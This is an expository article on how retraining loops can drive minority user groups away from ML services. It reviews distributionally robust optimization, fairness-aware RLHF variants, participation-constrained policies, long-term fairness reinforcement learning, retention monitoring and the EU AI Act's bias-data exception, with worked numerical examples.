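For a fixed threshold, training only has to minimize the average squared excess of the loss over the threshold, with losses below it counted as zero. At a threshold of 0.3, a request with a loss of 0.2 has no influence, and one with a loss of 0.5 counts four times as much as one with a loss of 0.4. The developer trains at several thresholds and keeps the model with the lowest value of the formula. The method is a small change to ordinary training and works with neural networks.

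In the −1/+1 example with absolute error, if 90% of users want −1 and 10% want +1, average-loss training gives an answer of −1, while DRO gives one close to 0, which is equally far from both groups.

### Protection over many rounds

In the squared-error version of that example, DRO gives an answer of 0 whatever the mix of users, as long as neither group is too small for the radius. Both groups then keep 37% of their users each round. A 10-user lead for one group shrinks to 3.7 after one round and 1.4 after two, whereas it grew to about 11 under average-loss training. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation of three groups at the corners of a triangle, equal shares were the only stable outcome under DRO.

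They also prove a more general result, which uses α_min as a floor for each group's share. It applies to a group that is above the floor now and supplies more than that share of newcomers. It also assumes that the total number of users is no higher than arrivals could sustain at the lowest departure rate any group can have. The group then stays above the floor in the next round if

its departure rate ≤ (its share of newcomers / floor) × lowest departure rate of any group

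For example, suppose the floor is 20%, the group supplies 30% of newcomers, and every group loses at least 10% of its users per round. The group can lose up to (30% / 20%) × 10% = 15% of its users per round without falling below the floor. If the fraction of users who leave equals the error rate, the group's error rate can be as high as 15%. DRO guarantees this if its bound on the error rate is at most 15%. If that holds in every round, the group never falls below the floor.

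Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice. A company would need to know how users respond to errors and how many new users join from each group. DRO can't meet the condition if no available model serves every group well enough.

The main test used the simulated classification task in which average-loss training abandons one of two equal groups. The threshold was 0.95, the best value for a smallest group of 20%, and the results were similar for any assumed minimum below 50%. In a separate test of different group sizes, DRO still classified 75% of the minority's points correctly when the minority was only 1% of users. A group that small is well outside the guarantee, and the result may depend on the task, since one line can classify both groups well.

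### Objections to DRO

Corrupted data can look like a badly served minority. Suppose 1% of recordings are garbled and have a loss of 1, while a minority with 20% of the recordings has a loss of 0.4. The garbled recordings contribute 0.01 × 0.7² = 0.0049 to the average squared excess over a threshold of 0.3, and the minority contributes 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. The garbled recordings have more than twice the influence, and someone could upload them on purpose. The usual statistical remedy, discarding extreme cases, could discard the minority too. Hashimoto and colleagues call it an open question whether a method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data. Group labels would help, since training could then reweight whole groups instead of single recordings.

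The bound can also be very loose. Suppose requests fail 10% of the time for the majority and 50% of the time for a minority that makes up 20% of users. With a radius of 16, the opponent can put all the weight on the 18% of requests that fail, so the bound is 100%, twice the minority's actual risk. The bound is valid, and it is tight when members of a group have similar losses. But training on a loose bound does little to prioritise the minority's failures over the majority's. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider DRO unsuitable for loans, admissions or criminal justice, where the people it singles out may not belong to the groups that have faced discrimination.

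DRO may also make the service worse for the majority. In the −1/+1 example with 90% of users on one side and absolute error, DRO raises the majority's loss from 0 to 1 to lower the minority's from 2 to 1. A company could therefore lose users overall. With squared error and equal arrivals, the balanced service levels off at about 316 users, while the one that favours a single group has 900 by round 30. The drawback is unusually large in these examples because the two groups want opposite things. In the autocomplete experiment, the majority's satisfaction fell only slightly.

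Whether to maximize the position of the worst-off is a question for political philosophy. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their aim to John Rawls's difference principle, but they don't take a side on that question. Rawls argued that a society organized this way would be stable because its minorities would consent to it. Critics reply that the principle is extremely risk-averse, or that it protects an abstract "worst-off group" instead of actual people. The economist John Harsanyi preferred to maximize total welfare with diminishing returns, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off, but large gains to others can still outweigh it.

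### Retraining that settles on a fairer outcome

Jin and colleagues propose a method closer to Harsanyi's view, though they don't describe it that way. To avoid outcomes that are stable but unfair, they change what each round of training minimizes, in one of three ways:

- The group penalty adds ρ × (the average of the groups' squared risks, weighted by group size) to the average loss.
- The individual penalty adds ρ × (the average squared loss per request) and needs no group labels.
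- Reweighting multiplies each group's share by 1 + ρ × (its risk in the previous round), then rescales the shares to total 100%.

The setting ρ controls how much extra weight high losses receive. Suppose the groups make up 90% and 10% of users and had risks of 0.1 and 0.5 in the previous round. With ρ = 5, their weights become 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, so the smaller group's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 21%.

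Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with the group or individual penalty converges to a single stable outcome if

ε × (1 + (1 + 2ρM) × β/γ) < 1

ε measures how strongly the next round's data depend on the current model and data, M is the largest possible loss, γ is the lowest curvature of the loss, and β is the fastest rate at which its slope can change. For reweighting, ρM replaces 2ρM. They also prove that, for two groups under the group penalty, a higher ρ never widens the gap in risk at the stable outcome. This result assumes that the larger group always has the lower risk and that a wider gap in risk leads to a wider gap in group size.

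Convergence is guaranteed only when ε is small. For squared error with a largest loss of 1, ε must be below 1/2 with no penalty, below 1/4 at ρ = 1 and below 1/12 at ρ = 5, so a stronger penalty requires users who respond less. If a service keeps 95% of its users each round, 95% of any change in the mix of users carries over to the next round. This makes ε at least 0.95, so the guarantee does not apply.

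The guarantee also doesn't cover one of Jin and colleagues' examples, in which 70% of users want an output of 1, 30% want 0, and the group with the lower loss gains share each round. Training on average loss gives an output of 0.70 in the first round, and eventually only the larger group remains. A group penalty of ρ = 1 would lower the first output to about 0.63. This is still closer to what the larger group wants, so that group's share would keep growing, but more slowly, reaching 72.5% after the first round instead of 74%.

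All three experiments simulated users leaving. In the first, two groups wanted averages of 0.3 and 0.7, and their shares shifted with their losses over 30 rounds. The second used credit records, with groups defined by age and borrowers who also adjusted their data to suit the model. The third used 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. All three methods reduced the gap in loss between groups and kept the groups closer in size, and higher values of ρ generally worked better. Reweighting appeared strongest in the first experiment and the individual penalty in the second. The third experiment used a small neural network, which doesn't satisfy the convergence condition, and two of the methods became unstable at ρ = 0.3.

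Jin and colleagues also warn that DRO itself can fail to settle, but their example shows only that one shortcut for it can. The shortcut fits each new model to the weights that were worst for the previous one. In the example, this makes the model's answer alternate between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, which is a good reason to avoid the shortcut. If the developer instead solves for the best model against all allowed weights, the answer is 0, the groups become equal, and nothing changes after that.

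### Worst-group training for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model with a reward model based on people's choices, as Meta did for its AI characters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. In one experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

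MaxMin-RLHF trains one reward model per group. If the groups are unknown, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the reward models, and repeats. In the paper's tests, this assigned every annotator to the correct group after four repetitions. The language model is then trained to increase whichever group's reward is currently lowest.

GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging by the first group's tastes and 60% of the time when judging by the second's. A model trained with a single reward scored 56% and 52% when the groups were equal in size, and 55% and 45% when the second group was a tenth the size of the first. The equal split is the fairer comparison because the paper describes its training users as evenly divided. Each figure comes from about 50 test questions, so the margin of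 error is about 14 points, but two other pairs of groups showed a similar pattern.

Training a separate reward model for each group causes a problem when a group is small, because each model learns only from its own group's data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of roughly 20% to bring the groups close to parity. Their alternative learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and uses each group's own data only to learn how that group differs. The table shows how well the responses matched the minority's preferences in writing film reviews and solving maths problems.

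| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained with perfect knowledge of the preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing data helped most when the minority was small, but on maths it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at minority shares of 15% and 20%. In a feedback loop, a method that needs plenty of data from a group protects that group less as its members leave. The groups were artificial, and formulas stood in for people's tastes.

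*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. The method gives each group a weight that rises as the group's losses accumulate. A correction for group size keeps small groups from falling behind just because they supply fewer examples.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model was trained to predict the most common answer in each country. Two of the five groups were behind before this stage of training began. The method gave those two more weight, which lowered the highest group loss and narrowed the gap between groups. It requires group labels, and Ramesh and colleagues say it has little advantage when groups have similar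 amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. They also warn that it may lower average performance, and offer a setting that balances average performance against that of the worst-served group. *Projection Optimization* (2025) likewise treats worst-group training as the extreme case of a family of rules that includes milder ones.

Helping only the worst-off group can leave other groups with worse service than they could have had. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) sets a separate target for each group on a list of groups that may overlap. A group's target is the satisfaction it would get from the single mix of responses that is best for its members. A group's distortion is this target divided by its actual satisfaction, so a distortion of 1 means the model meets the target.

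The test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and gender. The method received one simulated choice per person. Its worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned one mix for everyone. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the single mix was worse for the worst-served group than random choice. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups because its error term is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users from a group. If a group shrinks to a quarter of its size, the error term roughly doubles.

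Two recent methods also use group membership during training. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data, then continues training a copy on the minority group's data. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response's reward with rewards from the same preference group, so that a group with generally low rewards still provides a useful training signal.

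No published study appears to have tested these methods over repeated rounds with users free to leave. Chakraborty, Mukherjee, Ramesh, Brodkey and their colleagues all used a fixed population. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging preferences disadvantages minorities, but it used controlled data and changed only the reward-learning stage. *TPO* (2026) applies distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to preference training for diverse user populations, but involves no deployment.

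Research on repeated preference training has so far left out users who leave. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrains reward models on the newest language model's responses and notes that steady convergence is not guaranteed, but its users do not change between rounds. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users' tastes drift as they see more of the model's output, but a single set of preferences represents everyone, so no group can shrink. The closest test for language models is still Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete experiment, which only simulated users leaving.

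## Methods that plan for how users will respond

DRO protects a badly served group without predicting what its members will do. A company that can estimate how people react to better or worse service could plan for that reaction instead. Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, propose minimizing total loss while limiting how far the groups' participation rates may differ. The limit is

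(1/K) × [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_K − p̄)²] ≤ ε

where pₖ is the share of group k's potential users who use the system and p̄ is the average of these rates. The left side is the variance of the rates. With two groups it equals half the gap, squared, so ε = 0.0025 allows a gap of 10 percentage points.

### How treating users as fixed backfires

The paper illustrates the problem with two groups. Loss runs from −1 (best) to 0 (worst), so its negative can be read as quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The squares of the two groups' qualities can add up to at most 1, which means that better service for one group eventually costs the other. A group with quality q has a participation rate of

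1 / (1 + exp(−20 × (q − 0.62)))

At a quality of 0.5, 8% of the group participates. At 0.7, 83% does.

Suppose the company starts with a service quality of 0.77 for group 1 and 0.64 for group 2. Group 1 has more active users, so if the company treats participation as fixed, it improves group 1's service at group 2's expense. In the table, the company fully re-optimizes each round. Total quality is the sum of each group's quality times its participation rate.

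| Round | Quality, group 1 | Quality, group 2 | Participation, group 1 | Participation, group 2 | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 95% | 61% | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 99% | 17% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.17 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 0.98 |

The company expected the first change to raise total quality slightly, to 1.13. But most of group 2 left, so the total fell to 0.92, and loss and disparity both rose. Serving the groups equally, at 0.71 each, would have kept 85% of each group and given a total of 1.20. Raab and colleagues call the standard method repeated gradient descent. It takes smaller steps than this table shows, but in the same direction.

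### Anticipating the response

All three methods in the paper choose the next losses ℓ from those available by minimizing

w₁ℓ₁ + … + w_Kℓ_K + |ℓ − current ℓ|² / 2η

The last term keeps each step small, and η sets the step size. Repeated gradient descent uses the current participation rates as the weights w, which are 0.95 and 0.61 in round 0.

The second method includes users' responses in its objective. It weights each group by the true slope of total loss, which also reflects the people who would join if service improved. In round 0, the slopes are 1.69 for group 1 and 3.66 for group 2. Group 2's is larger because many of its members are close to joining or leaving. With these weights, the company improves group 2's service and ends up treating both groups equally, without any fairness rule.

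But the result depends on where the company starts. With initial qualities of 0.91 and 0.42, only 2% of group 2 participates, and a small improvement would attract hardly anyone. The second method then abandons group 2 and settles at a total quality of 1.00, though 1.20 is possible.

The third method, proposed by Raab and colleagues, also includes the predicted user response in the fairness constraint. Let H be the variance of the participation rates minus ε, the variance limit. Each step must reduce the predicted H by at least α × H, where α is a setting. In round 0 the variance is 0.028, so with ε = 0.0025 and α = 0.5, the next step must reduce the predicted variance by about 0.013. Once the variance is within this limit, the requirement loosens and the company can focus on lowering loss.

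They prove that this method converges to a locally optimal fair policy, meaning that no small change could reduce loss without breaking the limit. The proof requires small steps, a limit that the company can meet, and a disparity measure whose slope is zero only where disparity is lowest. The company must also know how small changes to its current policy would affect loss and disparity. Jin and colleagues say the method requires a fully known model of users' behaviour, but the theorem requires only these local slopes, which a company could estimate from A/B tests. The theorem doesn't limit how unfair the system may be before it converges.

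### Tests on census and film data

The tests used income data from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey for Alabama and film ratings from MovieLens. For each task, Raab and colleagues trained 100 classifiers that gave the groups different weights and let a simulated company use any mixture of them. Participation followed an S-shaped curve like the one above, and each test ran for 30 steps.

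- Income, two groups: the second method got stuck at an unfair local optimum, and repeated gradient descent ended with the highest disparity.
- Film preferences, men and women: the task was to predict from age, occupation and gender whether someone preferred mystery to adventure films more strongly than the median user. Only the third method met the fairness limit.
- Income, three groups: the groups earned below $60,000, between $60,000 and $120,000, or more. The third method increased disparity at some intermediate steps, which the researchers attribute to a large initial step size.

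In every experiment, the third method reached a fair local optimum, while the other two rarely did. But the researchers chose starting points and participation curves to show a variety of outcomes, so these results don't show how often the simpler methods would fail in practice. In the two-group income test, the groups were also the two classes the model had to predict, so a model that always predicted "high income" would be right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. This makes the conflict between the groups unusually severe.

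The tests support the claim that planning for departures can prevent them, if users behave as assumed. They leave out how losing users can make the model worse, because the company can choose from the same set of losses no matter how little data a group supplies. Participation in the tests also depends only on current service, so people who left come back as soon as quality improves.

### Equality by driving users away

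A service that nobody uses satisfies the fairness limit because its participation rates are equal across groups. The objective therefore has to rule this outcome out. Raab and colleagues assume that loss is never positive and that a group stops participating when its loss reaches zero, so every active user lowers the company's total loss. If loss were an error rate instead, each user would add to the total, and the company could reduce it to zero by losing every user.

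The assumption gives the company a reason to keep users, but the company still has to meet the limit. Suppose it has a separate model for each group, and the best quality it can offer is 0.9 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2. Almost all of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would participate. To bring the participation gap within 10 points, the company would have to worsen group 1's service until only half its members remained. Group 2 would gain nothing, and total quality would fall from 1.14 to 0.55.

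Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that common fairness measures encourage it by counting only the gaps between groups. They propose minimum rates instead. In the example, a minimum participation rate of 40% would not affect group 1, but the company could not meet a minimum of 60% until it improved its model for group 2. A minimum still allows a large gap between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* shows that the same equality rule can either raise a disadvantaged group or level down an advantaged one, depending on how burdensome compliance is for members of each group.

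 Levelling down in that 2026 paper means discouraging compliance in the advantaged group.

Other safeguards have drawbacks too. In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a study of environmental policy, a fair policy reduced the benefit to low-poverty areas. Guaranteeing those areas the benefit they would have had under a welfare-maximizing policy raised the necessary budget from 20% to at least 30% and left a larger disparity than the fair policy alone. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a simulated advertising platform met a fairness rule by making men worse off without helping women. Requiring the platform to show as many of the important ads as before prevented this.

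Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts who sees its housing ads so that the audience's mix of gender and estimated race stays close to that of the eligible audience. If 600 women and 400 men would each see an ad once, and the eligible audience is evenly split, Meta could equalize the numbers by showing the ad to 200 fewer women, without reaching any more men. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the settlement allows this kind of levelling down.

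They also ran the same ads with and without Meta's adjustment. The adjustment made audiences more balanced but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. An alternative that splits an ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost. The study is about access to ads and doesn't show anyone leaving Meta's platforms.

### Learning how people respond

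When a company doesn't know how people will respond, it can try to find out using reinforcement learning with a fairness constraint. An early example, *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), requires a lender to give loans to majority and minority members equally often over time. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to continuous decisions, such as where to set an acceptance threshold.

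In one formulation, the state is the current makeup of the population and the action is a classifier. Each round produces a loss and a disparity between 0 and 1. The learner minimizes total loss over H rounds while keeping total disparity within a limit. A limit of 5 over 100 rounds permits a disparity of 0.05 in every round, or 0.5 in the first ten rounds and none afterwards.

Their first algorithm, L-UCBFair, estimates the future reward and future fairness that would follow each decision. It adds a bonus for decisions it knows little about, and favours those with the highest value of

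future reward + ν × future fairness

The weight ν rises after an episode (a run of H rounds) in which estimated fairness falls short. Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the extra loss compared with the best policy and the disparity beyond the limit are both at most about

constant × H² × √(d³ × K)

after K episodes, ignoring a slowly growing factor. Here d is the number of features that describe the population and the decision. A hundred times as many episodes raises the bound only tenfold, so the bound on the average per episode falls by nine tenths.

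This guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Total loss in an episode cannot exceed H, so if H = 100 and both d and the constant are 1, the bound adds no information until about 10,000 episodes, or a million rounds. The guarantee also assumes that rewards and population changes are linear in the d features, and it lets fair episodes offset unfair ones.

The second algorithm, R-TD3, uses deep reinforcement learning and has no guarantee. It minimizes the sum over rounds t of

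(1 − t/H) × loss + (t/H) × disparity

In a 100-round plan, disparity therefore has a weight of 10% in round 10 and 90% in round 90, so people who apply early get less protection by design.

Yin and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated applicants. In one simulation, a high acceptance rate admitted more qualified people immediately but left fewer people qualified later. A myopic learner chose the immediate benefit. L-UCBFair accepted fewer qualified people at first, to the detriment of those it turned away, but qualification rates rose to high levels in both groups.

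In a simulation based on census income data, a myopic learner that was penalized for disparity in every round still became less fair over time. A learner that minimized the worst-served group's loss also left the groups with unequal qualification rates. Both reinforcement learners did better in the long run. These results support planning ahead in general, but they don't test whether it keeps a group in the user base, because people's qualifications change in these simulations but nobody leaves.

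### Aiming at a chosen long-run state

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, work backwards from the state a decision-maker wants to reach. They model each group as a Markov chain, in which a person's chance of moving between states, such as credit scores, depends only on their current state and a fixed policy.

Suppose that under a lender's policy, 20% of a group's low scorers move to a high score each round, and 10% of its high scorers drop to a low one. The share with high scores settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, wherever it started. If a one-time grant gave everyone a high score, the share would fall back to 68% after ten rounds. A lending policy that changed either rate would have a lasting effect.

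The method searches for a fixed policy whose long-run state meets a fairness target, and it requires the Markov chain to converge to a single such state. Because the policy is never retrained, a group's treatment doesn't depend on how much data it supplies. But the transition probabilities must also stay constant, so the guarantee no longer holds if who joins depends on the current mix of users or if a competitor opens.

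In one test, Rateike and colleagues used a criminal-records dataset of 5,278 people and simulated how decisions would change those people. They aimed for a gap of at most 1 percentage point between the acceptance rates of qualified people in two racial groups.

| What the method learned from | Long-run gap | Average gap over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| True behaviour, known in advance | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
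| Historical data | 7.0 points | 6.5 points |
| New data only, starting from scratch | 8.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Historical data, then ten rounds of updates | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |

Using historical data alone missed the target by a wide margin, and ten rounds of updates almost reached it. But the dataset records whether people reoffended within two years, so if each round took that long, ten would take 20 years.

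### When planning pays for itself

Fairness may reduce a decision-maker's returns less over time than it first appears to. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants who have an 80% chance of repaying. An applicant who repays has a 90% chance of repaying the next loan, which makes that loan worth 0.5 units on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the next application. Accepting a break-even applicant today therefore adds an average of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units later.

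*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* uses this reasoning to prove that a lender can do better for itself and for the worst-off group by giving fairness more than a small weight. In tests on US credit scores, policies with very low fairness weights left both the lender and the worst-off group worse off once borrowers' scores had changed. The paper warns that a lender judged on accuracy could also appear to improve because defaults make some borrowers easier to classify. It covers only one round of responses and assumes that everyone returns. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites earlier work on when affirmative action improves long-run outcomes despite short-term drawbacks.

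In the lending simulator by Palit and colleagues, people can stop applying. The simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and each approval temporarily makes further applications from the applicant's group more likely. Palit and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that accounts for how its policy changes later applications. Both learned for 1,000 episodes and then were used for another 3,000.

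| Learner | Goal | Profit, millions | Gap in average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates applications | Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 |
| Ordinary | Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | 0.4 | 745 |
| Anticipates applications | Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | 4.9 | 47 |

When both learners had the same goal, the one that anticipated applications made more profit and nearly closed the gap, although the ordinary learner's results varied widely between runs. But when the anticipating learner was rewarded for the poorer group's average wealth instead, women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's, and the gap was 3,082.

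### What these methods require

Unlike DRO, these methods require data on which group each user belongs to. A limit on participation rates also requires an estimate of how many people in each group could use the product but don't. Outcomes may also be missing, as they are for rejected loan applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* finds that the earlier long-term methods it reviews assume outcomes are available during learning.

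Estimating users' responses takes large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in a group's 60% participation rate, a company would need about 38,000 members of that group using the old service and another 38,000 using the new one. Small groups, which most need protection, may not have that many members. A/B tests also leave out former users.

A plan can fail if its assumptions about how users respond are wrong. In the two-group example, equal service keeps 85% of each group participating if both groups have a halfway point, the quality at which half the members participate, of 0.62. If group 2's halfway point is actually 0.70, only 54% of its members participate. Raab and colleagues' method could correct this error as new measurements arrived, while a fixed policy of the kind Rateike and colleagues propose would retain the error until someone revised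 the policy.

Learning can also harm people before the system becomes fair. Raab and colleagues warn that large violations may last for many steps, and that noisy measurements may temporarily increase both loss and disparity. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes a method meant to balance short-term and long-term fairness by combining a long-term constraint with a separate short-term adjustment. Rateike and colleagues suggest subsidies during the transition, though these would need funding.

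All these planning methods have been tested on simulated responses, even when the starting data came from real people. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment could truly validate their method, and that deploying it may be ethically fraught. Palit and colleagues point out that measuring long-term harm to a protected group would mean deploying rules expected to fail. A company could reduce the risk by testing only changes meant to help a badly served group. The job-site experiment by Ute and colleagues came close to this, but its result was inconclusive.

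## Detecting the loop in practice, and what the law requires

A company that has adopted none of these methods can still check whether it is losing a group of users. It can simulate how users respond to the system before release, then track who stays once the system is in use.

### Simulating users before release

Developers usually test fairness by comparing error rates between groups on data they have set aside. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) argues that this can mislead when a system affects its own data, because the test data may leave out people the system turned away and can't show how the system's decisions change later inputs.

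ML-fairness-gym is a free Google toolkit for building simulations in which a decision rule acts, the simulated population changes, and the rule receives some of the results before it acts again. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues used it to extend earlier studies of bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention.

In the lending case, two groups start with different credit scores, and a bank sets the score an applicant needs. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and the group's average, while defaulting lowers both. One version of the bank only maximizes profit. Another must also lend to the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. In the simulation, meeting this rule at every step did not equalize the groups over the whole period.

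| | Creditworthy applicants, group 1 | Loans to them | Creditworthy applicants, group 2 | Loans to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Both years | 400 | 290 (72.5%) | 400 | 230 (57.5%) |

Group 2 did worse overall because most of its members applied in the bad year. The same can happen to any group that shrinks while a service improves, and auditing each version separately would show no gap.

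The lending case has a fixed pool of applicants, so it can't show a group ceasing to apply. Dankloff et al., in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, write that research on long-term fairness mostly assumes participation doesn't change and overlooks applicants who disengage from a system they see as unfair. An operator looking for the loop would have to add departures and retraining, as Hashimoto and colleagues did.

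The result may depend heavily on how the operator assumes users will respond. In the −1/+1 example, a small gap between the groups grew under one retention formula and shrank under another, so an operator who tried only one could reach the wrong conclusion. *FairSense* (2025) runs a simulation repeatedly under different settings to estimate which ones matter most for long-term fairness. In its predictive policing case, one important setting was how often police discovered incidents outside the supposed hot spots. An operator could use the same approach to decide which user responses to measure first.

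However, repeating a simulation does not correct a wrong model of users. *FairSense* took its settings from earlier studies and describes its results as "what-if" analysis. Gohar and colleagues note that some researchers simulate only one step because other influences may dominate over longer periods. Palit and colleagues present their lending simulator as a test-bed rather than a universal method for achieving long-term fairness.

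### Tracking each group after release

Once real people use the system, the operator can measure quality and retention for each group and each model version. Suppose a service has 9,000 majority users and 1,000 minority users. Each month, it releases a new version, and 900 majority users and 150 minority users join.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per user per day | 30.0 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
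| Retention, all users | 89.5% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| Retention, majority | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Retention, minority | 85% | 80% | 74% |

Average engagement and overall retention rise with each version. Meanwhile, the minority's monthly departure rate climbs from 15% to 26%, and the group shrinks to about 850 users after the third month. All three versions could pass a one-week engagement test like Meta's.

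The operator can track quality by running every new version on a fixed set of requests from each group. The set still includes requests from people who have left. It needs occasional additions as people's needs change, and it can't represent anyone who never tried the product.

These figures don't show why the minority's retention fell. A rival may have launched a better product for that group, or a school that used the service may have closed. The operator can separate such causes from the model's effect by keeping a random set of users on version 1. If minority retention in this comparison group fell from 85% to 80% over the same period, outside causes would account for about 5 points of the drop and the newer versions for the other 6.

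The comparison group needs a steady supply of randomly chosen newcomers. At 80% monthly retention, only about 7% of its original minority members would remain after a year, and they would be unusually loyal. The method also works less well on a social network, where people may leave because their friends on the newer version have left.

Even a clear result would only link the new versions to users leaving. To test whether lost data made those versions worse, the operator could retrain version 3 with the minority's records weighted back up to their original share, then compare it with version 3 as first trained on the fixed set of minority requests. If the reweighted model did better, the minority's smaller share of the training data was part of the problem.

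A survey of people who left can reveal causes that logs miss, such as price or embarrassment at being misunderstood. But only about 250 minority users leave during version 3's month, and if a tenth of them reply, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. People who gave up in frustration may also be less willing to answer than people who moved to another city.

### Small groups and missing labels

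The comparison group may also be too small. A random 5% of users would include only about 50 minority members, for a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too wide to confirm the 6-point effect. Pooling a year of monthly results would narrow the margin to about 3 points, but by then the company would have released 12 more versions. Assigning half the minority to version 1 would give an answer sooner, with a margin of about 5 points, but it would keep many of them on an old model that might be worse for them in other ways.

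Many companies also don't know which users belong to which group. They can estimate membership from language or dialect, but mistakes hide part of the gap. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of minority users and wrongly labels 10% of majority users as minority. If the minority makes up a tenth of all users, more than half of those labelled "minority" belong to the majority. The 18-point retention gap under version 3 would then appear to be about 8 points.

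Asking users directly raises legal problems because EU law gives special protection to sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made an exception for detecting and correcting bias by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The article applies to providers and users of AI systems in general. It lets them process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. It specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

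The exception applies only when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. The company must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. In January 2026, before the law passed, the EU's data protection bodies recommended clearly limiting the exception's scope, according to the National Law Review.

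The deletion rule fits a one-time repair better than a feedback loop. If a company closes a gap and deletes its group labels, it will need to collect new ones to check whether the gap has returned. Article 4a also creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the Act's high-risk category.

### Documenting what the system optimizes

An outsider can't easily judge whether a system risks driving a group away without knowing what the company trains it to do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes that developers disclose this in a Reward Report, which would state what the system optimizes and what kinds of feedback it learns from. Developers would write the report before deployment and revise it as the system changes. It would supplement the "model cards" they already publish on how trained models perform and the "datasheets" on how they collected their data.

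The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has entries for who is responsible for the system, how to contact them, and over what period the system will optimize its reward. It also has entries for the planning horizon and the reason for using reinforcement learning or repeated retraining instead of a fixed model or hand-written rules. A report on Meta's AI characters would list engagement as the goal and a single reply as the horizon of the reinforcement learning stage. A reader could see from these two entries that nothing in that stage directly rewards keeping a group of users.

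The same entries would not show whether a group was leaving. The report would need retention figures by group, which are difficult to collect. The reports are also voluntary, so a company with something to hide has little reason to write one.

### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

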